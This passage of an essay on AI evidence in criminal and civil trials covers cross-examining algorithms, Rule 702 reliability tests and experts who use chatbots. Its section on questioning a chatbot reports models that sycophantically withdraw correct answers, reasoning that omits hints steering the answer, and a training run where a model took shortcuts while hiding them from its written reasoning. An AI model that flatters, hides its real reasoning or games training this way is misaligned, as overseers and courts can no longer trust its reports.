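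The programmer and the source code are not much help with a trained system, because its behaviour comes mostly from its training examples. Gideon Christian and Armando D'Andrea made this point about risk scores in a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, according to National Magazine's *How do you cross-examine an algorithm?* Even an engineer who designed the tool and agreed to testify could only partly vouch for what it was doing. For such systems, Welton recommends error rates, training data and direct access to the machine.

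### Running the machine again

Direct access, which Welton calls tinkering, comes closest to cross-examination because it lets the opponent ask what the machine would have produced from different inputs or assumptions. A defence expert could rerun the DNA software on the same readings but assume four contributors instead of three. If the likelihood ratio dropped from a million to fifty, the jury would learn how much the prosecution's figure depended on that assumption. With the risk score, the expert could change only the defendant's age. With the face match, the expert could submit blurred photographs of people whose identity is known and count how often the right name came first.

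Roth reports that the company behind TrueAllele offers defendants access to the program for a limited time and without the source code. Access to a program may not be enough without training. Defendants have complained that only law enforcement can attend the training courses for some forensic software, including Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones.

Tinkering has different limits from questioning a witness. Nobody can recreate a gunshot and the exact conditions in which the microphones picked it up. Developers update their software, so the defence may not get the version that produced the evidence. Even extensive tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and they may show that a score jumps without showing why. Welton nonetheless suggests that courts might grant access in every case, because it usually costs less than reviewing the code. The law professor Jennifer Mnookin would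 go further with computer simulations and admit them only if the opponent can alter their key inputs. Welton expects judges to balk at excluding otherwise admissible evidence on that ground.

Access could also let the defence retrain the system. If a face recognition system learned mostly from photographs of white people, the defence could retrain it on a more varied set and see whether the defendant's score fell. This could show whether a general bias affected the particular result, which a table of the training data cannot show, but few defendants could afford it.

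### Earlier outputs and contradictions

The opponent may confront a human witness with earlier statements that contradict their testimony, and US prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. Roth would extend this duty of disclosure to machines, so the defence would receive every run of the DNA software on a sample, every candidate that a database search returned, and the calibration records of a breath-testing machine.

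In *People v. Knight* (2020), a New York case that Welton cites, the prosecutors disclosed the thirteen most likely matches from a face search and withheld 230 other possible matches that the system returned for the same photograph. A defence lawyer who knows about the 230 can investigate whether any of those people lived nearby, and can show the jury how much work a human did to narrow 243 faces to one.

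Contradictory outputs need more careful interpretation than contradictory testimony. A person who changes their story has probably lied or forgotten something, but when a machine gives two results for one sample, a sensor may be failing or the operator may have adjusted the inputs until the answer came out right. The machine may also be designed to include randomness, so that small differences between runs are normal and only large ones are a bad sign. Consistent outputs prove even less, as with the tack that the appeal judges reproduced.

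Error rates avoid this difficulty by comparing outputs with the truth, but somebody has to know the truth. That is straightforward for face recognition, where people can label photographs with the right names. For a system that detects drowsy drivers, human labellers must guess who was drowsy, so they and the system may miss the same drowsy drivers. The overall error rate can also hide differences between groups, so a Black defendant needs the error rate for Black faces.

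### Licences and opposing experts

Individual defendants rarely have the time or money to test a program thoroughly. Academic researchers could test it once for everyone, but Roth reports that some have in effect been refused licences to study forensic software, and that companies sell certain programs only to selected defence experts. The computer scientist Nathaniel Adams has noted that no financially independent body had tested STRmix, the DNA program that produced the figure against Hillary. Roth proposes a presumption that defence experts and academics get a licence for any software the government uses to produce evidence of guilt. If companies worry about revealing secrets, trusted intermediaries could test the software confidentially, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs.

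A software licence is of no use to a defendant without someone who understands the software. David Sklansky, a law professor at Stanford, has therefore argued that the confrontation right should include access to an expert. This would change the purpose of the right considerably, because defendants would get a witness of their own instead of a chance to question the other side's. It still suits the problem, because the jury needs someone to explain the error rates found in testing, and a defence expert can do that.

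The opposing expert might rely on a second machine. Roth thinks a defendant who disputes an analyst's reading of a DNA mixture should be able to run the sample through a program like TrueAllele, even if the prosecution did not. She also mentions a proposal that one machine's opinion should never be enough to convict without support from another. The Hillary case shows the value of a second program. But agreement between two machines is weaker evidence than it looks if they learned from similar data or make the same assumptions. Two face recognition systems that both do badly in poor lighting can easily pick the same wrong person.

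### Questioning a chatbot

Cross-examination seems to need no substitute when the source is a chatbot, since counsel could question it in open court. They could ask why it had concluded that Smith did it, whether it had considered other suspects, and how sure it was, and it would answer fluently. Whether the answers would help a jury depends on how the model produces them.

A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Because of this procedure, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. An officer who reports that a chatbot identified Smith may have got that answer on the first attempt, or on the ninth after eight answers that named somebody else or nobody. Most systems let developers reduce the randomness, which makes the answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

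A chatbot's answers also depend on how the question is worded and how the evidence is presented. An officer might ask a leading question like "Did Smith do it?", but even the order of the facts can matter. A summary of the file that begins with Smith's criminal record may lead to a different conclusion from one that begins with his alibi. Human witnesses are suggestible too, but a neighbour who testifies saw something before anybody questioned her. The chatbot observed nothing itself and has only the text it was given and what it learned in training.

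The model also tends to back down when challenged. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. If counsel replies "Are you sure? I think you've made a mistake," the model may apologise and withdraw a correct answer. Such a withdrawal by a human witness would be the high point of a cross-examination, but its value as evidence when it comes from a chatbot depends on how much more often the model withdraws wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model backs down 60% of the time when it was wrong and 50% of the time when it was right. The likelihood ratio of a withdrawal is then 60 to 50, or 1.2, and the jury learns almost nothing from it. If the model backed down on only 5% of its right answers, the ratio would be 12, and a withdrawal would be good evidence of a mistake. To estimate these rates, somebody has to challenge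 the model on many questions whose answers are already known, because counsel can't learn them by questioning it about Smith.

Asking the model for its reasons raises a further problem, because an explanation given afterwards is new text, composed in the same way as the original answer, and the model need not have any record of how it reached that answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like a note made at the time, but that reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now old. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer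 and no trace of the hint.

Google has since described how training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the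 cause.

This was one small run, and the shortcuts were ways of cheating on training tasks, which is very different from reaching conclusions about a crime. Google gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Still, a court would usually not know whether a developer had put training pressure on a model's reasoning, on purpose or by accident. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it could come from a sound model or from one that had learned to leave the suspicious parts out.

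Human witnesses also give reasons that are not their real ones. Cross-examination works fairly well against this because counsel can look for a motive in the witness's life, such as an old quarrel, and jurors know from experience how grudges affect people, but they have no such experience with language models.

A conversation with the chatbot in front of the jury would therefore mostly produce more output, no more trustworthy than the first answer. Either side could keep trying until it got a dramatic exchange. Questioning tests credibility when it is run as an experiment. An expert could give the model the same police file two hundred times, swapping Smith's name with another suspect's and changing the order of the statements, and count how often the conclusion depended on the name or the order instead of the evidence. Testing the model on files from solved cases would then show how often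 it was right. This is Welton's tinkering again, done before trial and reported by a person whom the other side can cross-examine. Being able to talk to the machine mainly makes the experiment easier to run.

### What judges and jurors do with it

Somebody still has to weigh the information that all these substitutes produce. Roth worries that jurors left to themselves might defer irrationally to machines because machines seem objective. Experiments give this worry some support, though the effects tend to be modest.

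The largest recent study of people who work in the law is *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work, of whom 42% were lawyers or law students and fewer than 3% were judges. Each respondent read profiles of real defendants, estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years, and could revise that estimate after seeing a second one. The researchers attributed the second estimate at random to a survey of people like the respondent, an experienced judge or an algorithm, without changing the number. They measured how far the respondent moved toward it. Someone who began at 40%, received advice of 60% and ended at 50% had given the advice a weight of one half.

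Respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm and the judge were about equal. 79% of respondents gave the advice less than half weight. In a second experiment, respondents decided whether to issue a search warrant when a source was 75% sure of having recognised the suspect. They trusted a face recognition program about as much as an eyewitness, and both somewhat more than an anonymous informant. When deciding the length of a prison sentence, they followed the algorithm about as closely as a judge, but less closely than a probation officer or prosecutor.

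Respondents' stated views of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. A lawyer or judge who claims to be sceptical of AI may likewise still defer to it. However, respondents were making quick decisions about written scenarios, and nobody challenged the algorithm. The researchers had also described it as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers who had analysed thousands of records, which is roughly what a proponent would tell a court. The survey ended in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, so attitudes may have changed.

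Studies of the general public conflict. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, a Japanese study, cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. It also cites one in which participants thought a human judge's decision fairer than a robot's. Both experiments asked about AI as a decision-maker, and a juror who objects to a robot judge may still believe a DNA program.

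In a study closer to a trial, *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) analysed the responses of 569 mock jurors to a transcript about an attempted robbery. The only evidence was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from the defendant's car. Some jurors read only the firearms examiner's testimony. Others also read about an algorithm that scored the match between 0 and 1, with testimony from one of its developers. When the examiner reported a match, 62% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the examiner ruled the gun out. Adding the algorithm made no discernible difference, even though jurors said they understood it less well than they understood the examiner.

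The experiment does not establish that jurors ignore algorithms, because almost nine in ten had rated the examiner's comparison in the top two categories for reliability, which left little room for the algorithm to raise the ratings. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not show whom jurors would believe if the two conflicted, as STRmix and TrueAllele did. A 2018 study of fingerprint software, which Rogers and Vanderplas also mention, may be more troubling. Jurors thought the defendant about equally likely to have left the print whether the software reported that the match was ten times or 100,000 times more probable if the prints came from the same person than if they did not. They seem to have hardly used the number, neither deferring to it nor rejecting it.

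Cross-examination can sometimes make jurors more discerning about experts. In *Individual versus group decision making* (2017), mock jurors heard two experts whose science differed in quality. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's work made the jurors more sensitive to the difference, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. Some earlier studies found no such benefit, perhaps because their mock jurors never deliberated. Rogers and Vanderplas's jurors did not deliberate either. The experts in the 2017 experiment were human, but the flaws were in their science rather than their honesty, and most of a machine's flaws are of the same kind. An opponent who has obtained the error rates and run the other inputs could use both to expose those flaws when questioning the proponent's expert.

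The easiest safeguard to provide is an instruction from the judge. Roth thinks courts give too few of these instructions, and notes that jurors who see a photograph seldom hear how the lens, angle or camera position may have affected it. A judge could tell jurors that a face search returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

Jury instructions can make jurors doubt good evidence as much as bad. New Jersey's detailed instruction on eyewitness identification tells jurors about matters such as whether the officer running the identification procedure knew who the suspect was. In an experiment, 335 mock jurors watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification, and heard either this instruction or a standard one. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction. But the detailed instruction did not help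 jurors tell strong identifications from weak ones, and they discounted both equally. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could likewise lead jurors to discount a sound DNA calculation as much as a chatbot's guess.

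## Expert opinion: the reliability test applied to AI

Jurors who cannot tell a sound DNA calculation from a chatbot's guess have much the same difficulty telling good human experts from bad ones. In the United States, the main protection against a bad expert is a judge who examines the expert's method before the jury hears the result.

An expert's opinion draws on special knowledge that jurors lack. Jurors know from experience how easily a witness can mistake a face in the dark, but few can judge whether the marks on a broken bolt support an engineer's conclusion that it failed from metal fatigue. The engineer did not see the bolt break and is usually hired by one of the parties. Cross-examination may expose a weak method, but only if the opposing lawyer understands the method and the jury can follow the questions.

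### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., excluded the result of an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure, because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Several states, including New York and Washington, still use this test. It spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but it works badly when a whole field shares a mistake. For example, the people who practised bite mark comparison accepted it, and courts admitted it for decades.

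*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced *Frye* in the federal courts. Two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess whether an expert's method was sound. The Court suggested five factors: whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges may weigh these as the case requires. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to all experts, including those who rely more on experience than on science.

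Rule 702 contains the federal test. A qualified expert may give an opinion if the expert's knowledge will help the jury and the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, is the product of reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court’s “Gatekeeping” Responsibility* explains that, since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the proponent must show the court that these requirements are more likely than not met.

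Judges should have been applying that standard already. In its explanation, reprinted in Open Casebook, the advisory committee points out that *Daubert* mentions the standard only in a footnote and that some courts had failed to apply it to reliability. Those courts tended to leave doubts about an expert's data to the jury, as a matter of weight. The burden of proof matters a good deal for AI because often nobody has tested the system in the relevant conditions. If the opponent had to prove unreliability, the lack of tests would favour the proponent.

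The amendment also changed the last element. Rule 702 used to require that "the expert has reliably applied" the method, as the deleted text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* shows. The new wording covers the opinion itself, so a judge can stop an expert who applies the method correctly from overstating the result. Forensic science prompted some of the concern about overstatement. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic evidence. The committee could not, because its notes may only explain real changes. The note to the 2023 amendment does warn forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their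 method is subjective, according to JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*.

English criminal courts also require expert evidence to be sufficiently reliable, and a statutory code requires forensic laboratories to show that their methods are valid, as Singh and Devi (2026) note in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*. English law relies more heavily on the expert's duty to the court, which overrides any duty to the party paying the expert. English civil cases seldom have a jury, so a judge who doubts an expert's method often gives the opinion little weight instead of excluding it.

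### Questions to ask about a model

The requirement of sufficient data applies twice to a trained model. The expert needs good data about the case, such as clean readings from a swab, and the developers needed training data that represent the people or things the model assesses. A risk score built on the records of people arrested in one state may predict poorly in another, where the police make arrests for different reasons. The two populations need not be identical, but somebody should have checked the score's accuracy in the place where the court intends to use it.

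A model has many error rates, and the relevant one depends on what the proponent wants to prove. If prosecutors offer a positive finding, the judge mainly needs to know how often the system gives a positive finding for the wrong person. If the defence offers a negative finding, as Nick Hillary's lawyers might have done with TrueAllele's, the judge needs to know how often the system misses the right person. A single accuracy figure that averages the two can look good even when one of the rates is bad.

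The conditions of a validation study matter as much as its result. The president's science advisers reviewed DNA mixture software in 2016 and considered it reliable for mixtures from up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. The studies available at the time covered little beyond that. An analyst who ran the same software on traces from five people was extrapolating from its results on easier samples.

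The version tested in the study should also be the one that produced the evidence. When a programmer corrects one line of ordinary software, a reviewer can often work out which results might change. Retraining a model may change all its weights, and the only sure way to find out how its outputs have changed is to test it again. The company behind an online chatbot can replace the model without telling users, so an expert who does not record the date, the version and the prompt may be unable to say what produced the answer.

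Peer review usually covers a published technique, not the commercial product used to produce the evidence. A paper on how neural networks compare faces does not establish that one company's program does it well. Courts must also decide whose acceptance counts as general acceptance. Millions of people use chatbots, but the *Frye* standard requires acceptance in the relevant scientific field, not by the public.

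In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple murder case in Washington State, the choice of field largely decided the outcome. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The defence hired a videographer with no forensic training, who sharpened the blurred footage with a commercial program, Topaz Video AI, according to *When AI Invents the Pixels* in Criminal Legal News. Such programs use patterns learned from other videos to predict the missing detail. That may suit film-makers, who want a picture that looks right.

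The judge held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence had to show that this field accepted the program, and failed. Forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the program and could not reproduce its results. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that the judge also feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the program. The decision looks right, because the jury needed to know what the phone had recorded. Defence lawyers who want strict scrutiny of AI might bear in mind that the test here excluded a defendant's evidence.

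### Validity in general and as applied

The 2016 review distinguished two things a court needs to know about a forensic method. Foundational validity means studies have shown that the method can produce correct results at a known rate. Validity as applied means the people in this case used the method properly, under conditions those studies cover, and reported the result without exaggeration. The last two elements of Rule 702 correspond roughly to this distinction.

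A method can pass one part of the reliability test and fail the other. STRmix had been studied elsewhere, but the court in the Hillary case excluded its result because the laboratory had not done its own validation studies. An operator may also follow every instruction for a system that nobody has shown to work. This failure is easier to overlook because a careful log of each step makes the result look sounder than it is.

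Validity in general is harder to establish for a general-purpose model than for a DNA program, which does one job. A chatbot can summarise a contract, estimate damages and interpret an X-ray, and its accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, makes a similar point about lawyers' use of AI. He argues that a lawyer needs evidence about a particular tool on a particular task, and finds that New York's rules and guidance on legal AI repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist.

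### A face match through each element

Suppose a ceiling camera films a robbery. The police use software to search a database for matches to a still from the video, and it ranks Smith third. A trained examiner compares Smith's photograph with the still and is ready to testify that they show the same man.

The examiner's knowledge must help the jury. Jurors can compare the two photographs themselves, but people are bad at matching strangers' faces, so a trained examiner can probably help. The software's ranking is less clearly helpful, because a rank of third does not show how similar the faces are.

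The data in the case are mainly the still image. The judge would want to know how many pixels the face occupies and whether anybody altered the image before the search. If an officer had pasted open eyes over the robber's closed ones, the search would have been partly for somebody else's face. The training data also count, because a system trained on few faces like Smith's may distinguish poorly between men who look like him.

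The method has two stages, and each needs its own testing record. The software's record is the better of the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face recognition programs from many companies, which is more testing than most forensic methods get. But many such tests use posed photographs. Singh and Devi cite an experiment by Maria Cuellar and colleagues in which leading programs misidentified darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people when the images were degraded. An error rate from passport photographs would be a poor guide to the software's accuracy for Smith if he is dark-skinned and the still is blurred.

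Even a correct error rate can mislead a jury. Suppose the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in a million comparisons. If the police already suspect Smith and compare his photograph with the still, an innocent Smith has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If they instead search the 641 million photographs that Baker and Hobart report the FBI could use, the same rate produces about 641 false matches on average. An examiner who told the jury "one in a million" after such a search would be giving the error rate for a single comparison.

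The search also makes the examiner's job harder, because the software returns the innocent people, out of millions, who most resemble the robber. A study in which examiners compared random pairs of strangers would therefore overstate their accuracy. A suitable study would give examiners candidates returned by a search, leave the true culprit out of some of the lists, and measure how often examiners identified an innocent person. It should use the software version and threshold that the police used.

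Standards exist for some steps, such as how an examiner describes facial features, but they help only if the police followed them. Many US police departments have policies that treat a facial recognition match as a lead and not as an identification, so a prosecutor could hardly argue that the field accepts a match as proof of identity.

The last element concerns the opinion itself. The examiner might honestly testify that the faces share many features and that no difference rules Smith out. Testimony that the man in the still is Smith would need studies showing how often examiners are right when they make identifications from images this poor. On these facts, the court should exclude testimony that the man is certainly Smith, but might well admit the cautious version. It should probably exclude the software's ranking, because nobody has measured how much weight it adds.

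### Watermarks scored against Daubert

In July 2026, Tamim and Khan tried scoring an AI system directly against the five factors. Their paper, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods as possible court evidence. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's word choices that lets a detector later recognise the text as machine-made.

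In the KGW method, for example, the program divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, based on the previous word or word fragment, and nudges the model towards green. The detector recreates the lists and counts the green words. Human writing should contain about as many as chance predicts, so a large excess suggests that a machine wrote the text. Unigram uses the same two lists throughout. SynthID-Text, which Google developed, chooses words through a kind of tournament. The researchers tested an open-source version of it, not the system that Google runs.

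The researchers generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, and the detectors missed most of them even though nobody had altered the texts: 21 (70%) for KGW, 25 (83%) for Unigram and 24 (80%) for SynthID. A small language model then paraphrased the texts, and the researchers kept 846 paraphrases that preserved the meaning. Where the detector had found the original watermark, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 runs for KGW, all 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID. On paraphrased human writing, KGW and Unigram gave no false alarms in 237 runs each, but SynthID gave 10 in 184 (5.4%), and one of the texts it flagged was a standard typing test sentence.

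Tamim and Khan gave all three methods the same result on the Daubert factors. The methods passed on testability and peer review, failed on error rate and standards, and partly passed on general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not yet. Tamim and Khan agree that laboratories can measure error rates, but they argue that the rates vary too much with the model, the settings and later edits for an expert to quote one in a particular case.

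The texts were only 50 tokens (words or word fragments) long, which probably explains many of the misses. The KGW detector reported a watermark when the green count was at least four standard deviations above chance. If half the vocabulary is green, 25 green tokens out of 50 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the detector needs at least 40, or 80% of the text. In a text of 200 tokens it needs 129, or about 65%. The detector might do far better on longer documents, so a court would want results for texts as long as the one in dispute.

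The paraphrasing results also matter less than the researchers suggest. They imagine a defence lawyer paraphrasing the prosecution's text in court to show that the watermark disappears, but this does not show that the original had no watermark, just as wiping a fingerprint off a glass does not show that it was never there. For a positive finding, the important figures are how often the detector flags watermarked text and how often it flags human text. SynthID flagged 20% and 5.4% respectively, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, which is weak. KGW flagged 30% of watermarked text and no human text in the test. Its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, which would still give a ratio of about 19. A negative finding is nearly worthless for every method, since the detectors missed most watermarked text even before it was paraphrased.

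So the five factors gave identical scores to methods with different strengths, and the right answer for the same detector can depend on which side offers it and for what purpose. The researchers found a similar weakness in their own points system. It gave Unigram a conditional pass with the minimum score, 40 out of 60, even though Unigram had the worst miss rate of the three.

### Experts who use chatbots

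Most cases so far have concerned a human expert who used a general-purpose chatbot for part of the work. In *Matter of Weber* (New York, October 2024), a beneficiary complained that a trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. His damages expert assumed a sale in 2004, calculated what the proceeds would have earned in an investment fund, and checked the figures with Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not recall his prompt or explain how Copilot worked.

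The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in the same fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, another $948,209.63 and a third a little more than $951,000. The differences were small, but Schopf thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

Like the appeal judges in the map pin case, Schopf tested only whether the output could be repeated. The three sums differ by only about 0.3%, which might not matter to a damages award. A better test would have compared them with the right answer, which anyone can calculate from the fund's published returns. Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and its calculations reliable enough for court, and took its advice to consult experts as a sign that its developers knew it needed supervision. But that answer is generated text like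 any other, and a model trained to sound confident might have answered differently without being any better at arithmetic.

The ruling is better supported than the experiment. Schopf applied *Frye* and found no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general, let alone for this use. He contrasted this lack of evidence with *Wakefield*, where experts had explained TrueAllele's mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed studies. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing. The damages opinion had already failed for other reasons, including that the trust did not own the property until 2008.

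The dispute over expert evidence in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) concerned the witness's honesty more than the software. Opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to block it, and the state filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it. He stood by his substantive claims, and the state asked to file a corrected version.

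Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to admit Hancock's declaration. He had signed it under penalty of perjury without running the software he normally used to check citations in academic articles, and she found that this "shatters his credibility with this Court". She did not fault him for using AI and accepted that the mistake was innocent. Because courts apply the evidence rules less strictly at that early stage, she did not run a full Daubert analysis. She admitted a similar declaration by another professor and suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI.

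In a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion that killed three people at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, 3M's expert wrote much of his report with ChatGPT. Survivors alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* takes its title from one of the expert's prompts. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how lawyers suspended his deposition (pre-trial questioning under oath) for three hours to collect 350 pages of his ChatGPT conversations. In one exchange, he had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at.

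3M tried to withdraw its expert witness, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of his report but defended his credentials, according to Irish Legal News (2026). In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to a press release from the law firm Arnold & Itkin, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. Nobody can tell how much the expert affected the verdict. In September, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's share of the report at more than 80%.

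Ordinary discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, worked well here because the prompts were written evidence that the expert had decided on the conclusion before looking for reasons. This is an old problem with hired experts, but the opponent normally has to infer it from the report.

An expert's use of a chatbot does not always make his testimony inadmissible. In a dispute over the design of a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting logs, the expert had finished his report before he asked ChatGPT how best to fix a hammer head to a handle. The answer matched his opinion. The defendant tried to exclude his testimony partly because he had used ChatGPT, but Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert’s Opinion as to a Safer Design* reports that the court admitted it. His opinion would have been the same without the chatbot, whose agreement added little support.

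### Disclosure in England

English reformers have concentrated on making experts disclose how they used AI. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, opened a consultation on AI in court documents (Mosby 2026, *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*). It proposed requiring experts to explain whether and how they had used AI, except for transcription and administrative tasks (Mondaq, *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*). The council thought that failing to disclose could sometimes put erroneous evidence before the court, but it saw little reason to require disclosure when an expert used AI only for research or to extract material from long documents.

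Its later report recommends a rule requiring experts to disclose when they used AI to produce or inform a significant part of a report. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, told a conference of expert witnesses not to wait for the rule. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she expects a declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She sees the main danger as experts "outsourcing" their opinions.

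The exception for the tool's name seems too broad. An opponent who wants to find a validation study or repeat Schopf's experiment needs to know which system to test, and preferably which version. A description of the method may be enough if a chatbot tidied the prose, but not if it supplied a figure.

A family case from the same year, *Cornwall Council v M*, shows the danger that concerns Smith. An independent social worker used Copilot to generate a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give the report considerable weight. Reading a Copilot draft carefully would not necessarily have fixed the problem. Williams separates errors that appear in an AI-generated text, such as an invented quotation, from omissions, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work.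 For example, if a draft left out a grandmother's offer to help, a reviewer could not tell from the text alone.

### Does a model resemble an expert?

Rule 702 begins with a witness's qualifications. A degree and twenty years of practice are indirect signs of competence, and judges rely on them because few experts have a measured success rate. Developers can test a model on thousands of cases with known answers, so Daubert's error rate factor arguably suits models better than most of the human experts judges designed it for. Some of these experts have done badly when researchers tested their methods.

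But the test record covers only the kinds of cases that were tested. A competent expert given an unfamiliar alloy will often recognise the problem and refuse to give an opinion. Some models can abstain, but many systems, including the face search, return an answer regardless. Proponents therefore need to show that the case falls within the tested range, which a conscientious human expert would partly do for them.

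An expert's duty to the court and fear of disgrace are meant to discourage partisanship, though Houston shows that they do not always succeed. A chatbot has no career to protect and will generally try to help with the task it receives. If the task is to exonerate 3M, even a good argument is weak evidence that 3M was not at fault. A fair test would give the model each side's instructions separately and check whether its conclusion changed. Judges also examine whether an expert's reasoning supports the conclusion, and it remains unsettled whether a system that cannot give reasons could pass the reliability test on its track record alone.

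The remaining case is an expert who merely repeats a machine's output. US courts allow experts to rely on other people's work but generally not to present another person's opinion as their own. An analyst who reports a likelihood ratio from STRmix comes close to doing that, since no human could redo the calculation by hand. But a doctor who reports a temperature also repeats a machine's output, and no one objects because thermometers are reliable. Repetition is acceptable if the proponent has shown that the machine is reliable for the task. In *Weber*, neither Copilot nor the expert's own calculation had passed such a test, so the opinion had no reliable basis.

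To help decide what to test, a judge can ask whether the expert would have reached a different conclusion if the output had been different. The maul designer would not have, so the court could concentrate on his own reasoning. The DNA analyst would have, so the court needs to examine the software as well as the analyst's own choices. Many experts will say that they fall somewhere in between and that they used professional judgement to check the output. A judge can examine that claim by asking how often the expert has overruled the program, and whether the expert or the program turned out to be right. An expert who has never overruled it may still testify, but the proponent then has to prove that the program is reliable, and the expert's credentials add very little.

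## AI output with no expert: the draft federal rule

A party that offers AI output through an ordinary witness or a written certificate may avoid Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. Besides relevance, the party then mainly has to prove authenticity.

### An accuracy test among the authentication rules

Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate an item, which means showing that it is what its proponent says it is. One of them, Rule 901(b)(9), is evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Read literally, this requires proof that the machine works, but only to the low standard for authentication, not the higher one in Rule 702.

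The law professor Edward Imwinkelried thinks the provision is in the wrong place and should be repealed, because the other entries help to identify a particular letter, recording or image, while this one concerns systems that can produce any number of them. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence committee, agreed in October 2025 that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability. But he advised against repealing it because courts may need it for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors.

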